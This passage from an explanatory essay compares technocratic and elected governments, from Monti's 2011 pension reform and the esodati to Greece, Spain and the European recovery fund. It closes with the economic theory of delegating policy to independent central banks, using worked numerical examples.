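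Baccaro and Locke found that the reform's projected savings were roughly comparable to those of Berlusconi's failed plan, which had counted on 8,000 billion lira (about €4 billion) from pensions in the 1995 budget. Franco judged that the reform did not significantly change the long-term path of spending. *Fiscal Implications of Pension Reforms in Italy* (2005), which allows for changes in when people retire and in the taxes they pay, does find substantial gains for the public finances once the reform is fully phased in, but those full gains were decades away.

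### Monti's pension reform of 2011

Monti's government had little time to reform pensions. The labour minister, Elsa Fornero, was a pensions economist, and her team wrote the reform in twenty days. Ministers met each union separately to tell it what the reform contained, and they made no concessions when all three main confederations went on strike.

The law applied the 1995 formula to all contributions made from January 2012, including those of the older workers whom Dini had exempted. It abolished the system that let people retire when their age and years of contributions added up to a set total. It also brought forward and extended a link between retirement ages and life expectancy that Berlusconi's government had introduced in 2009. The pension age for women in the private sector rose to 62 in 2012 and was due to reach 66 by 2018, according to La Gazzetta del Mezzogiorno. For two years,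 the government also stopped adjusting pensions above about €1,400 a month for inflation.

*Il problema degli esodati e le salvaguardie dalla riforma Fornero* (Salerno, 2016), written for Italy's Parliamentary Budget Office, reports expected savings of about €88 billion between 2012 and 2021. Actuaries at INPS, the state pensions agency, later put the figure at €80 billion after subtracting the cost of exemptions. The actuaries expected the yearly savings to disappear by 2045, according to Blitz Quotidiano, which makes sense if people who retire later draw larger pensions.

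Monti's reform thus delivered large savings much sooner than Dini's, but it was only part of Italy's pension adjustment. Fornero (2015), in *Riforme previdenziali tra vincoli di breve periodo e obiettivi di lungo termine*, quotes state accountants who attributed about two thirds of the savings expected by 2060 from reforms since 2004 to measures that party governments had passed before the Save Italy decree. Fornero also accepts that the speed and lack of consultation caused harm, especially to people who had already left work.

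### The esodati

Italian firms that wanted to shed older workers often paid them to leave early, with redundancy pay or a lump sum that would last until their pensions began. When the 2011 law moved the pension date back, sometimes by years, people who had signed exit agreements could end up with neither a job nor a pension. Italians called them *esodati*, from the word for exodus.

The government had foreseen the problem but misjudged its size. The reform included a safeguard that let some of these workers retire under the old rules, and ministers set the number of places at 65,000. Unions said 400,000 people were affected, and a report by INPS then put the total at 390,200. According to FIRSTonline, INPS had sent that report to the labour ministry before the decree setting the 65,000 figure was signed.

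The two official figures measured slightly different things. The 65,000 places were for people who would be allowed to retire under the old rules in 2012 and 2013, whereas INPS was trying to count everyone in the affected categories. Parliament and successive governments kept extending the safeguard. By the end of 2015 there had been seven rounds with 196,530 planned places, which the government later cut to 172,466 because some rounds had attracted too few applicants. FIRSTonline (2016) reported that by June 2016 INPS had accepted 127,632 applications and was paying 101,837 pensions.

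These later numbers suggest that 65,000 was much too low, but they don't confirm 390,000. They also aren't an exact count of the original victims, because later rounds admitted people whom the first had excluded, such as workers whose temporary contracts had run out. The underestimate is still clear for one group, people who were paying voluntary contributions to complete their pension record. The first safeguard had 10,250 places for them, and by the seventh round the planned total was 56,140.

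The safeguards cost €11.4 billion, about 13% of what the reform was supposed to save. Salerno blames both the politicians and the administration. Nobody had clearly defined who counted as an *esodato*, and in 2012 the ministry and INPS were still arguing over the data. Better information on the main groups would have allowed a single, well-designed measure at the start.

This was an unusual failure of expertise, because Fornero knew the subject as well as almost anyone in Italy. But the ministry lacked information about thousands of individual agreements, which was scattered among INPS, employers and the unions that had negotiated many of them. Three months of talks like Dini's would probably have revealed the problem earlier. It is less certain that they would have produced the right number, since the unions' own figure now looks too high. A longer transition would have protected more of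 these workers without requiring a count, but it would have reduced the savings Monti needed immediately.

### Where Monti gave way

After Save Italy, Monti had much less success with reforms meant to make the economy more competitive. In early 2012 his government tried to open up the markets for taxis, pharmacies and legal services. The professions called strikes. Berlusconi's party, which many of their members supported, reminded Monti that laws had to pass parliament, where the party held great power. Each profession won significant concessions before any law passed.

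The next dispute was over Article 18 of the labour code, which required firms with more than 15 employees to take back workers if a court found they had been wrongly dismissed. Employers said this discouraged hiring. After two months of talks, the government announced that it would weaken the rule without the unions' agreement, and Confindustria called the plan historic. The unions and the centre-left Democratic Party then lobbied Monti into softening it. The final law let courts order reinstatement when an employer's economic reasons for a dismissal were implausible. Employers were angry about the retreat, and unions still disliked the change. Fornero later wrote that the government's earlier break with the unions over pensions had hurt it in this labour reform.

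Monti also tried to abolish Italy's provinces, the layer of government between towns and regions. Local politicians from both left and right opposed it, and the attempt failed.

Culpepper explains this pattern with the idea of unmediated democracy, in which neither elected parties nor broad social groups actively support the government. Parliament keeps it in office, but no party organisation defends its policies to voters and no union asks its members to accept them. In December 2011 Monti could do without such help because politicians feared that Italy would default on its debt. A party could vote for higher taxes and a higher pension age while telling its supporters that there was no choice. That argument was much weaker for taxi licences, which had no obvious effect on Italy's borrowing costs. As the sense of emergency faded, the parties returned to protecting their own supporters, and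 Monti had no organised allies to push back.

This account convincingly explains why the budget passed. It is less clear how much of the later trouble came from fading fear, because the measures also differed in whom they hurt. Save Italy spread its costs over tens of millions of people, while the later reforms threatened small, organised groups with allies in parliament. Taxi drivers and pharmacists began resisting in January, when Italy's borrowing costs were still very high. An elected government might well have given in to them too. Culpepper accepts that organised interests were powerful whoever governed, but argues that lasting reform needs a social coalition behind it, which Monti's government had hardly tried to build.

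### Who brought down Italy's borrowing costs

Monti's most urgent task was to reduce Italy's bond spread, the extra interest on its bonds over German ones. According to Culpepper, the spread fell from 5.19 percentage points in November 2011, when Monti took office, to 3.22 in March 2012, a drop of nearly 40%.

Fornero credits the Save Italy decree with lowering the spread. She says its pension reform and property tax restored foreign confidence, and that the spread began to fall when the decree came out. She has an obvious interest in this version, though the timing fits. Culpepper agrees that Monti succeeded at first but leaves open whether other causes contributed. He thinks the European Central Bank's interventions from July 2012 probably did more than Monti to keep the spread down later.

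The central bank had also acted before July, lending European banks about €1 trillion for three years at low interest in December 2011 and February 2012. Italian banks used some of the money to buy Italian government bonds. The first loans went out in the same month as Save Italy, so it is unclear from the fall in the spread which mattered more. The two were also partly connected, because the central bank had written to Berlusconi's government in August 2011 asking for reforms, with pensions and the labour market at the top of the list. Monti's pension reform may have made it easier for the central bank to help Italy. His budget probably contributed to the early fall, though nobody has managed to measure by how much, and the later calm seems to have owed more to the central bank.

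### Draghi had money to spend

Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank at the time, became Italy's prime minister nine years later in much easier financial conditions. *Super Mario 2* (Garzia and Karremans, 2021) compares the two governments. Monti had to take money from Italians, whereas Draghi had more than €200 billion of European funds to distribute after the pandemic.

This changed how the parties behaved. Monti had wanted party politicians in his cabinet, but the parties refused to share responsibility for unpopular cuts. In 2021 most were eager to join Draghi's. ANSA's *Draghi government sworn in* (2021) lists four ministers from the Five Star Movement, three each from the Democratic Party, Berlusconi's Forza Italia and the League, and one each from two smaller parties. Experts took many of the most important posts, including the economy, justice and the interior.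 Garzia and Karremans expected the experts to set the main direction while the parties made sure some of the money reached their own voters.

The European Union paid in instalments, and each payment depended on Italy meeting agreed targets and reforms. A party that blocked a reform could therefore cost Italy a known sum by a known date. This threat was much more precise than the fear of default that had helped Monti, and it applied even to reforms that didn't directly affect borrowing costs. Under this pressure, parliament passed major changes to civil and criminal procedure that the justice minister, Marta Cartabia, had drawn up.

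Draghi's competition law originally included opening up the taxi market, but the parties removed that provision in July 2022 after drivers went on strike. Taxi drivers had now defeated two expert-led governments in ten years, Monti's while it was cutting spending and Draghi's while it was increasing it. This is some evidence that Monti lost to them less because of austerity or his lack of party ministers than because of their political strength.

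### What later governments kept

Dini's reform lasted. Romano Prodi's elected government negotiated changes to it with the unions two years later, as Eurofound reported, but the contribution formula remained and became the basis of Monti's law. But Culpepper notes that Berlusconi's governments after 2001 reversed the wider budget discipline of the 1990s.

Monti's pension law also survived, although courts and elected governments weakened parts of it. In 2013 the Constitutional Court struck down a special levy on pensions above €90,000 a year, and in 2015 it struck down the freeze on inflation adjustments. According to FIRSTonline, the head of the Parliamentary Budget Office estimated that a full refund would have cost €17.6 billion in 2015, so the government repaid only part of the money and favoured people on lower pensions. The court had also refused in January 2015 to allow a referendum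 on the pension reform.

In 2019 a coalition of the Five Star Movement and the League introduced Quota 100, a temporary scheme that let people retire at 62 with 38 years of contributions. Draghi replaced it in 2022 with Quota 102, which raised the age to 64. Rogari, in *Pensions*, reports official estimates that exceptions to Monti's law and earlier reforms, mainly Quota 100, cost almost €40 billion between 2019 and 2023. Later budgets tightened the rules again. In 2026 the standard retirement age was 67, and the law still linked it to life expectancy. Elected governments gave back a substantial part of the savings for a few years but did not repeal Monti's law.

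Later governments abolished Monti's tax on main homes for most owners. Matteo Renzi, a party politician, went further with the two reforms that Monti had failed to complete. His government replaced reinstatement with compensation for most unfair dismissals of workers hired from March 2015. A referendum to undo that change failed in 2025 because too few people voted. Renzi's government also ended direct elections to the provinces in 2014, but voters rejected the constitutional reform that would have abolished the provinces.

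Draghi's reforms have been tested for less time. Giorgia Meloni's government, elected in 2022, delayed the new criminal procedure by two months and then let it take effect. Draghi's competition law required towns to hold open tenders for the right to run beach businesses, but Meloni's government postponed the deadline to 2027. The European money has probably protected some of the other reforms, because the Commission could withhold later instalments if Italy undid a reform it had already been paid for. After the last payments, due by the end of December 2026, an Italian government will be able to reverse these reforms without losing any of the money.

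## Whether elected governments could have made the same reforms

Monti's cabinet turned a severe pension reform into law within five weeks of taking office. Judging whether party politicians could have done the same requires knowing what they did in a similar position. Comparing the number of reforms under technocrats and under politicians would not settle the question, because technocrats tend to take office when a country is close to default and the main parties have already agreed to let them act.

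Comparing how many reforms technocratic and party governments pass runs into what statisticians call a selection problem. Suppose technocrats pass eight major reforms a year and party governments pass three, a gap of five. If all the technocrats governed during crises, the right comparison is with what party governments would have passed in those same crises. If that number is seven, the technocrats account for one of the five extra reforms and the crises account for the other four.

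The parties' consent also makes the comparison harder. McDonnell points out that Italy's main parties of left and right gave up the roles of both government and opposition when Monti arrived. A party prime minister with the same majority might have passed the same bills. The comparison can also be biased against technocrats, because parties often call them in after their own attempts have failed, which would leave technocrats with the hardest cases. Comparing countries under similar pressure removes part of the crisis's effect, but it cannot separate the effect of a technocrat's work from that of unusually broad party support.

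### Five countries after 2010

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, recommends reforms to its members and tracks how far they act on them. Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain were among the countries whose responsiveness rose most between 2008–09 and 2010–11, according to International Business Times' *Structural reforms needed even in recovery*. Papademos and Monti took office only in November 2011, so nearly all of the increase came under party governments. The OECD's *Economic Policy Reforms 2013* (2013) found that action was particularly intense in euro countries receiving financial assistance or facing direct market pressure. Outside pressure fits this pattern better than the type of government, although countries with many outstanding recommendations also had more room to improve.

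| Country | Who governed | Outside conditions | Some of the main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Two party coalitions in turn | European and IMF loans, 2010–2013 | €6 billion budget adjustment for 2011; law to raise the pension age to 68 by 2028 |
| Portugal | Party coalition, with a technocrat as finance minister until 2013 | European and IMF loans, 2011–2014 | Lower severance pay; cuts to public pay and pensions |
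| Spain | Socialists, then the People's Party | Market pressure; European loan for the banks from 2012 | Pension age to reach 67 by 2027; cheaper dismissals |
| Greece, 2011–2012 | Papademos's technocrat-led coalition | Second European and IMF programme | Debt exchange; minimum wage cut |
| Greece, before and after | Party governments | Three successive programmes | Pension laws in 2010, 2012 and 2016; cuts to public pay |
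| Italy | Monti's technocratic cabinet | Market pressure; no rescue loan | Immediate pension reform; property tax |

Ireland is the strongest evidence that a country could adjust without technocrats. A coalition led by Fianna Fáil negotiated the loans in late 2010 and passed the first budget under them, although it was heading for a heavy election defeat. The Fine Gael and Labour coalition that replaced it reversed a one-euro cut in the hourly minimum wage but otherwise largely kept to the programme. Ireland left the programme on schedule in December 2013.

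Irish politicians may have had an easier task, however. *The Democracy of European Fiscal Consolidation* (Pipal, 2015) compares Ireland with Greece and Italy and draws on research suggesting that governments can tighten budgets more easily in liberal market economies, where firms and workers deal with each other mainly through markets. Southern European economies rely more on organised groups that can resist budget tightening. Ireland had also entered the crisis with fairly low public debt, before a property crash and banking collapse drove it up. Ireland's success therefore doesn't prove that Greek or Italian parties could have done the same.

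Portugal and Spain are closer comparisons. Portugal's president, Aníbal Cavaco Silva, proposed a technocratic government in 2011 and again in 2013, but the parties carried on governing. Pastorella's thesis therefore lists Portugal among the "paths not taken". Before the 2011 election, both the outgoing Socialists and the centre-right parties that went on to win had accepted the terms of the country's €78 billion loan. In early 2012 the new government agreed changes to labour law with employers and one of the two main union confederations.

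Portugal's party government was partly technocratic, because Prime Minister Pedro Passos Coelho gave the finance ministry to Vítor Gaspar, an economist from outside the parties. Even with Gaspar in office, the government could not carry out all its measures. In September 2012 it announced that workers would pay higher social security contributions while employers paid less. Huge crowds protested, and the government dropped the plan within weeks. The Constitutional Court had already struck down the government's suspension of holiday and Christmas bonuses for public employees and pensioners.

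Spain was the country most like Italy, since both were large southern economies under market pressure that never entered a full rescue programme. In 2011 the Socialist prime minister, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, negotiated a pension reform with unions and employers that gradually raised the retirement age from 65 to 67 between 2013 and 2027. Mariano Rajoy's conservative government then changed labour law by decree in 2012 without the unions' agreement. It cut compensation for unfair dismissal from 45 to 33 days' pay per year worked and kept the reform in place through a general strike. Monti softened his own dismissal reform that year after the Democratic Party objected, but Rajoy's party had a majority and did not need other parties' votes.

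The OECD (2014) reported that foreign investors were returning to Ireland, Portugal and Spain by early 2014, even though public debt was still 129% of national income in Portugal and 125% in Ireland. None of the three had been led by a technocrat. The investors' return is weak evidence about reform, because the European Central Bank's 2012 promise to do whatever was necessary to preserve the euro had reassured them about all these countries. But it does show that a country could regain access to lenders without an unelected prime minister.

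### What Papademos added in Greece

Papademos governed for six months and had a narrower task than Monti. He had to secure a second package of loans and complete an exchange of old Greek bonds for new ones worth much less. European governments and the IMF approved the package in March 2012, adding €130 billion to the €110 billion they had promised in 2010. In the exchange, private lenders gave up a little more than half the face value of about €200 billion in bonds. European leaders had agreed on a reduction of roughly that size in October 2011, when the Socialist George Papandreou was prime minister, so Papademos's government completed a deal that had already been outlined.

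The loans came with harsh conditions. Greece cut its minimum wage by 22%, with an additional 10% for workers under 25, according to the OECD. When parliament voted on the programme in February 2012, 199 of its 300 members supported it, and the two largest parties expelled more than 40 of their members for rebelling.

Elected Greek governments passed measures at least as painful. Papandreou's government had already cut public pay and reformed pensions in 2010. The February 2012 programme left large spending cuts for later, and Samaras's coalition had to find them after the June election. That November, with only 153 votes, it passed a package of more than €13 billion that raised the pension age from 65 to 67. Syriza, a left-wing party that won power in 2015 by promising to end austerity, accepted a third programme the same year and reformed pensions again in 2016.

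A technocrat's main contribution in Greece seems to have been political. Samaras's New Democracy had voted against the first programme and refused to serve under Papandreou. With the technocrat Papademos as prime minister, Socialist and conservative ministers could sit in the same cabinet and support the same loan, at a time when a few weeks' delay could have meant default. After the election, the two parties governed together again under Samaras, a party leader, which suggests that they needed a neutral prime minister for a transition rather than for the reforms themselves.

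### The recovery money in Spain and Italy

The European recovery fund is a better comparison, because Spain and Italy used it under the same rules at the same time. Italy's plan was worth €194.4 billion and contained 184 reforms and 430 investments. Spain's was worth €163 billion, with 197 reforms and 397 investments. Pedro Sánchez's minority coalition carried out Spain's plan throughout. Italy was governed first by Giuseppe Conte's coalition, then by Draghi's technocrat-led cabinet, and then by Meloni's party government.

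*Silenced contestation* (Capati, Christiansen and Fernández-Pasarín, 2026) examines why such large plans caused so little conflict, even though both countries had fragmented parliaments, powerful regions and a history of arguing about European conditions. It draws on official documents, press reports and interviews with 11 people, including civil servants, party officials and regional authorities. The paper argues that there was little conflict because prime ministers in both countries concentrated control in their own offices, relied heavily on experts and gave parliament very little to decide.

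Sánchez's government never put the plan or its first three revisions to a direct parliamentary vote. It carried out the main reforms through decrees that parliament could accept or reject but not amend. In Italy, both chambers were still discussing Conte's draft in late March 2021, while Draghi's government was rewriting it. Draghi presented a provisional new version to parliament five days before the plan was due in Brussels. Meloni's government later moved more control into the prime minister's office. Draghi hired the consultancy McKinsey, and Spain used Deloitte, PwC, KPMG and EY.

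Elected leaders could therefore govern in the style people associate with technocrats. Spain's government also included an actual technocrat, the economy minister Nadia Calviño, who had been a senior European Commission official and belonged to no party.

The governments differed much more in how reliably they could pass laws. Every parliamentary group except Meloni's supported Draghi. In Spain, Sánchez's labour reform, which the government had negotiated with unions and employers, passed by 175 votes to 174 in February 2022 only because an opposition member voted for it by mistake. A wide-ranging decree that included judicial reforms also passed by one vote, 172 to 171.

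Capati and colleagues credit Draghi's government with meeting all the plan's targets and securing the full payments for 2021 and 2022. By September 2025 Italy had received about €140 billion, or 72% of its allocation, compared with €71 billion, or 44%, for Spain. The gap doesn't show that Draghi's experts managed the money better, because Italy received part of its total under Meloni and the gap consists entirely of loans. Spain had received slightly more in grants, €55 billion to Italy's €51 billion.

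Centralisation also produced mistakes like the miscounting of the *esodati*, this time because an elected government lacked local knowledge. The Spanish region of Galicia received €34 million to create nursery places, on terms that a ministry in Madrid had fixed in detail. About half of Galicia's young children already attended nursery and demand for more places was low, so the region sent €22 million back. A Galician official told Capati and colleagues that the ministries defined projects rigidly, whatever each region needed.

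### What larger samples show

Statistical studies can compare many more ministers than a case study can, and can allow for some of the differences between crises and normal years. Few such studies exist. In a 2015 conference paper, Alexiadou and Gunaydin found that social spending in 13 West European countries tended to fall under technocratic finance ministers. The association remained after they controlled for financial crises and other factors. Alexiadou leaves open how much of it came from the ministers' own preferences and how much from voters' willingness to accept cuts in a crisis.

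In a later paper, *Who's to Blame*, Alexiadou tried to deal with that problem by analysing 13 European countries since 1980 with two-stage least squares. The first stage predicts when a government will appoint a technocrat, using a factor that is assumed to affect spending only through the appointment. The second stage relates spending to the predicted appointments instead of the actual ones. If that assumption holds, the method removes the part of the association that arises because governments in trouble both appoint technocrats and cut spending. The assumption is hard to verify, since most things that influence the choice of finance minister also influence the budget.

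Her initial results suggest that technocrats at the finance ministry did affect social policy, even allowing for financial crises. But welfare spending also fell under experienced ministers with a background in economics. This weakens the claim that only unelected experts can make cuts, because such ministers are often technopols, or politicians with economic training. In *Technocrats in Cabinets*, Alexiadou used 25 years of European data and found that technocrats were associated with more welfare cuts and more labour market liberalisation than either party politicians or other expert ministers, especially during economic crises. So technopols may move policy in the same direction as technocrats, but less far.

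The evidence on labour reform is thinner. Alexiadou cites McDonnell and Valbruzzi's finding that technocrat-led governments in Europe were associated with market-friendly labour reforms. She adds that only 13 such governments had held office during grave economic or political instability. Thirteen cases are too few to separate the effect of the technocrats from that of the instability.

Kaplan (2016) studied economic policymakers in 16 Latin American countries between 1960 and 2011 and found that left-wing governments tended to appoint economists with mainstream training to show voters that they would manage the economy soundly. In boom years, however, these governments were more likely to choose unorthodox economists who worried less about deficits.

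Among 225 economic ministers in 16 countries, budget balances were about one percentage point of national income higher under those with mainstream training in economics. This estimate allows for growth, unemployment, IMF programmes and left-wing governments, and it corrects for how likely each government was to appoint such a minister. Past hyperinflation was associated with a larger improvement, of two to three points, even after accounting for the minister's training. The memory of hyperinflation therefore seems to have mattered more than the minister's training.

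The definition of technocrat in the Latin American data is also much broader. The data cover central bank governors as well as ministers and classify people by education rather than by whether they had a party career, so they are better evidence about economic training than about freedom from elections. All of these studies measure how much governments cut or liberalised, not whether the country was better off as a result.

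### Hungary, Bangladesh and Nepal

Hungary had an expert cabinet before the euro area's debt crisis began. In 2008 the country needed about €20 billion in loans from the IMF, the European Union and the World Bank. The Socialist prime minister, Ferenc Gyurcsány, had lost public trust after a recording leaked of him admitting he had lied about the economy, and he stepped down in 2009. Parliament replaced him with Gordon Bajnai, a businessman who had served as his economy minister without joining the party. McDonnell counts Bajnai's cabinet as fully technocratic, like Monti's, though Pastorella describes Hungary as a case of a discredited party keeping its influence through technocrats.

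In about a year, Bajnai's government raised value-added tax from 20% to 25%, abolished an extra month's pension payment and passed a gradual rise in the retirement age from 62 to 65. Gyurcsány's elected government had already cut the budget deficit from more than 9% of national income in 2006 to less than 4% in 2008. So party politicians had been able to make large cuts, but by 2009 Gyurcsány no longer had the authority to make more.

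Viktor Orbán won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and could have repealed all the reforms. He kept the higher retirement age, though he let women retire after 40 years of work and child-raising, and he raised value-added tax again, to 27%. His government later brought back the extra month's pension in stages from 2021. The reforms that lasted longest were those that kept saving or raising money, while a popular benefit returned once the state could afford it.

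The interim governments of Bangladesh and Nepal took power after uprisings. Muhammad Yunus, an economist who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on small loans to the poor, became head of Bangladesh's government in August 2024, three days after Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the country. The president had dissolved parliament, so the government legislated through ordinances, which would lapse unless a new parliament approved them. Yunus had far more freedom from elected politicians than Monti did, but he still faced opposition. When his government split the national tax authority in two in 2025, tax officials went on strike, and the government agreed to revise the plan.

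Yunus sought the parties' agreement on constitutional reform. Expert commissions drafted proposals, and months of talks produced the July Charter, which most of the major parties signed in October 2025. It included a new upper house and a ten-year limit on anyone's time as prime minister. Voters approved it in a referendum held on the day of the February 2026 general election. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party, which won the election, had signed with reservations, including that it opposed filling the upper house in proportion to parties' votes. Its members then declined to take a separate oath to join the council that was supposed to put the charter into effect. The interim government could plan the reforms in detail and win a popular vote for them, but only the elected parliament could carry them out.

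In Nepal, the former chief justice Sushila Karki became prime minister in September 2025 after youth-led protests brought down the government. Her main task was to organise an election within six months. Her government reopened voter registration by ordinance and set up an inquiry into the killing of protesters. She handed over power after the election in March 2026. She is best compared with Europe's caretaker prime ministers, because she had no mandate for economic reforms that her elected successors could keep or undo.

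### Speed, content and durability

Expert-led governments often acted quickly, and so did elected governments with similar powers. Zapatero announced cuts to public pay on 12 May 2010, and the Spanish parliament approved his emergency decree on 27 May by 169 votes to 168. The Italian parliament took about as long to approve Monti's emergency decree, Save Italy. Zapatero's decree would have failed with one fewer vote, whereas Monti had votes to spare. When elected governments moved slowly, as Spain's did on pension reform, they had usually chosen to negotiate.

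The claim that elected politicians could not make these reforms is wrong as a general rule. Spain, Greece and Italy all legislated for a retirement age of 67, and Spain and Greece did so under party governments. Spain spread the change over many years, whereas Italy made people wait longer almost immediately. Samaras's elected government in Greece also imposed its increase abruptly, under pressure from lenders, so the difference in speed was not simply between politicians and technocrats. The statistical studies are compatible with a narrower claim, that technocrats cut welfare somewhat more deeply than politicians would have done in the same crisis. The Greek case supports another, that a technocrat can sometimes get rival parties to act together when neither will serve under the other's leader.

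Whether a reform lasted depended little on who had passed it. An Irish government cancelled the planned rise in the pension age to 67 shortly before it was due in 2021. Sánchez's labour reform undid parts of Rajoy's, and Syriza abolished the lower minimum wage for young Greeks in 2019, seven years after Papademos's government had introduced it. Brousseau (2025), in *Policy Recommendations, Institutions and Culture*, examined how countries had responded to the European Union's reform recommendations since 2010 and found no major reversals when a new majority took power. Reforms more often stalled before they were completed, because introducing a bill is easier than passing it and putting it into practice. This is a particular problem for expert cabinets. Most last about a year or less, so they usually depend on elected politicians to finish even the reforms they pass quickly.

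## Why policy is delegated to independent agencies, and what central banks have delivered

An independent agency, unlike an expert cabinet, can run a policy for decades, so the case for creating one can't rest on an emergency. Economists have developed that case mainly for central banks, which influence inflation, employment and the cost of borrowing by setting short-term interest rates. Central banks also provide some of the best evidence on whether the case is right, because nearly every country has one and many have changed how independent theirs is.

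### Time inconsistency

A government can gain from unexpected inflation. If unions and employers agree wages for the year expecting steady prices, and prices then rise, real wages fall and firms hire more workers. The real value of the government's debt also falls. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) estimated that one percentage point of surprise inflation cut the real value of American public debt by about $10 billion at 1981 levels.

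People learn to expect such surprises, and Barro and Gordon's model works out what happens then. Society's loss in a given year is

*L* = (*a*/2)π² − *b*(π − πᵉ).

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages, *a* is the weight on the harm that inflation does, and *b* is the benefit of each point of surprise. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 4, a little more inflation always brings a benefit of 4 per point and does harm of π per point. A government free to choose will therefore raise inflation to 4, whatever people expect.

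| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero inflation promised, and the promise is binding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero inflation promised and believed, then the promise is broken | 0 | 4 | −8 |
| No commitment | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Society does best, with a loss of minus 8, when the government breaks a promise of zero inflation that people believed. But people can work out what the government will do, so they expect inflation of 4 from the start and build it into their wages. Inflation is then 4, and because nobody is surprised, employment is no higher than before and society has a loss of 8. Zero inflation stops being the best policy once wages are fixed, which is known as the time inconsistency problem.

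The government in Barro and Gordon's model has the same goals as an ordinary citizen and understands the economy perfectly, so neither better politicians nor more knowledge would help. It needs some way to bind itself. The commitment argument for independent central banks is therefore an argument for insulation from politics, not for expertise, although people often defend the banks on both grounds.

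A government might also keep its promise because it wants to protect its reputation. Barro and Gordon suppose that after a broken promise people expect the bad outcome for one year and then trust the government again. Breaking a promise of zero inflation brings a gain of 8 this year and a loss of 8 next year. Next year's loss counts for less, so the government would break its word, and nobody believes the promise. A promise of somewhat higher inflation can be credible. If the government values next year's loss at 90% of this year's, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is about 0.2. At 50% it is about 1.3. Reputation is therefore a weak restraint on a government that expects to lose office soon and cares little about what happens afterwards.

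### Rogoff's conservative central banker

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example above, a banker who weighs inflation four times as heavily stops at inflation of 1 instead of 4, and people, knowing this, expect 1. Measured by society's own weights, the loss is 0.5 instead of 8.

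A banker who refused to accept any inflation would respond badly to shocks, such as a jump in oil prices, that push up prices and threaten jobs at the same time. Raising interest rates enough to stop all of the inflation would put more people out of work, and most people would rather accept some inflation and some unemployment.

Adding shocks to the example shows how this changes the choice of banker. Suppose a shock of 6 points hits every year, as often good as bad, and policy can only divide it between inflation and employment. Society's loss from each part is half the square of that part. The government would split the shock evenly, 3 and 3. The banker who puts four times as much weight on inflation would let 1.2 points fall on inflation and 4.8 on employment.

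| Who sets interest rates | Usual inflation | Loss from usual inflation | Loss from shocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government | 4 | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| A banker with four times the weight on inflation | 1 | 0.5 | 12.2 | 12.7 |
| A banker who accepts no inflation | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |

With shocks this large, the strictest banker does slightly worse than the government would. If the shocks were only 1 point, the strictest banker would do best of the three. Rogoff's general result is that the ideal central banker gives inflation a large but finite extra weight.

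This remedy works only because the central banker's priorities differ from the public's, whereas people normally want a delegate who shares their goals. A banker who shared the public's priorities exactly would face the same temptation as the government and give in to it. This difference in priorities also makes the arrangement fragile, because in almost any year the public would prefer somewhat looser policy than the banker chooses, and the remedy fails if the government can dismiss the banker for refusing to loosen it.

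### Which tasks suit officials and which suit politicians

Time inconsistency also affects taxes. A government would like to promise investors low taxes on new factories and then raise them once the factories are built. Yet countries hardly ever let an independent agency set tax rates. The economist Alan Blinder suggested in 1997 that parts of fiscal policy could work that way, and the Business Council of Australia proposed something similar for taxes in 1999. The commitment argument alone cannot explain why these ideas were not adopted while central bank independence spread worldwide.

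In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini approach the question by comparing policymakers' goals. A politician wants to be re-elected, which requires satisfying voters just enough to beat the alternative, so any further effort is wasted. A senior official, such as a central bank governor, wants to look competent to other professionals and future employers, so every improvement in results helps. In both cases, results depend on ability, effort and some luck, but outsiders see only the results.

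How hard each of them works depends on how much ability varies from person to person. If almost anyone could do the job, the official has little reason to try, because good results are weak evidence of talent. The politician tries harder, because a bit more effort can easily decide whether voters are satisfied. If ability varies a great deal, the official tries harder, because good results now make him or her look talented, while the politician's fate depends mostly on how much talent he or she turns out to have.

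The difference can be large in the model. Suppose luck has a standard deviation of 1, the disutility of effort is half its square, and re-election and reputation are equally valuable. When the standard deviation of ability is 0.5, the politician's effort is 0.36 and the official's is 0.20. When it is 3, the politician's effort falls to 0.13 and the official's rises to 0.90. Officials do better on difficult tasks in this example even though they are no more able on average. Alesina and Tabellini write that officials "have stronger incentives to pretend that they are gifted."

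Technical work such as setting interest rates, managing public debt and regulating industries fits this description, and other experts can judge it better than voters can. Foreign policy fits less well, because politicians nearly always keep it even though it is difficult and ability surely varies. A longer draft of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2005) argues that an official needs a goal that can be written down in advance, and will keep pursuing it even if the public changes its mind, while a politician follows the public. Most people agree year after year that inflation should be low, but they don't agree for long on what foreign policy should achieve. One solution is for politicians to set the goal and officials to choose the means, as in Britain, where the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England sets the interest rate.

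Politicians also have an advantage when a good policy badly hurts some people. Alesina and Tabellini give the example of a needed highway that damages property along its route. A politician can compensate the owners and still leave the majority better off. An official told to build the best highway may build a better one, but has neither the authority nor the motive to compensate anyone. Dini, though an unelected expert, did bargain this way when his pension reform spared older Italian workers, but he had no fixed mandate and needed parliament's votes, so he was working under a politician's constraints.

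Redistribution is a harder case. Suppose a policymaker has 12 units to divide among three voters. A politician who needs a majority gives 6 each to two of them and nothing to the third. An official with clear instructions to be fair gives each of them 4. Voters who don't know which of them the politician would leave out should prefer the fair official, who spares them the risk of getting nothing. But an official without clear instructions might give all 12 to one person, and then the politician is the safer choice. In a complicated society, a fair division is usually hard to specify.

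There is a little evidence that delegating the distribution of public money can work. In India, an independent Finance Commission distributes money to the states by set criteria such as poverty, while a Planning Commission that included politicians used to distribute other funds. *Why Do Politicians Delegate?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2005) cites research by Stuti Khemani, who found that the independent commission's transfers matched the goal of fairness more closely. But Alesina and Tabellini add that politicians will resist giving up this power whatever voters want, because handing out benefits helps them win elections. They argue that, in general, the tasks politicians choose to delegate are not the ones society would be best off delegating.

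Delegating to officials can also limit the power of organised interests. A company can legally support a politician's campaign, but it has to bribe an official to get the decision it wants. Officials are therefore harder to capture where courts are strong, which makes them suitable for regulating electricity or water companies. This advantage may disappear in countries with weak courts. Alesina and Tabellini also accept that a company can tempt a regulator with a well-paid job later.

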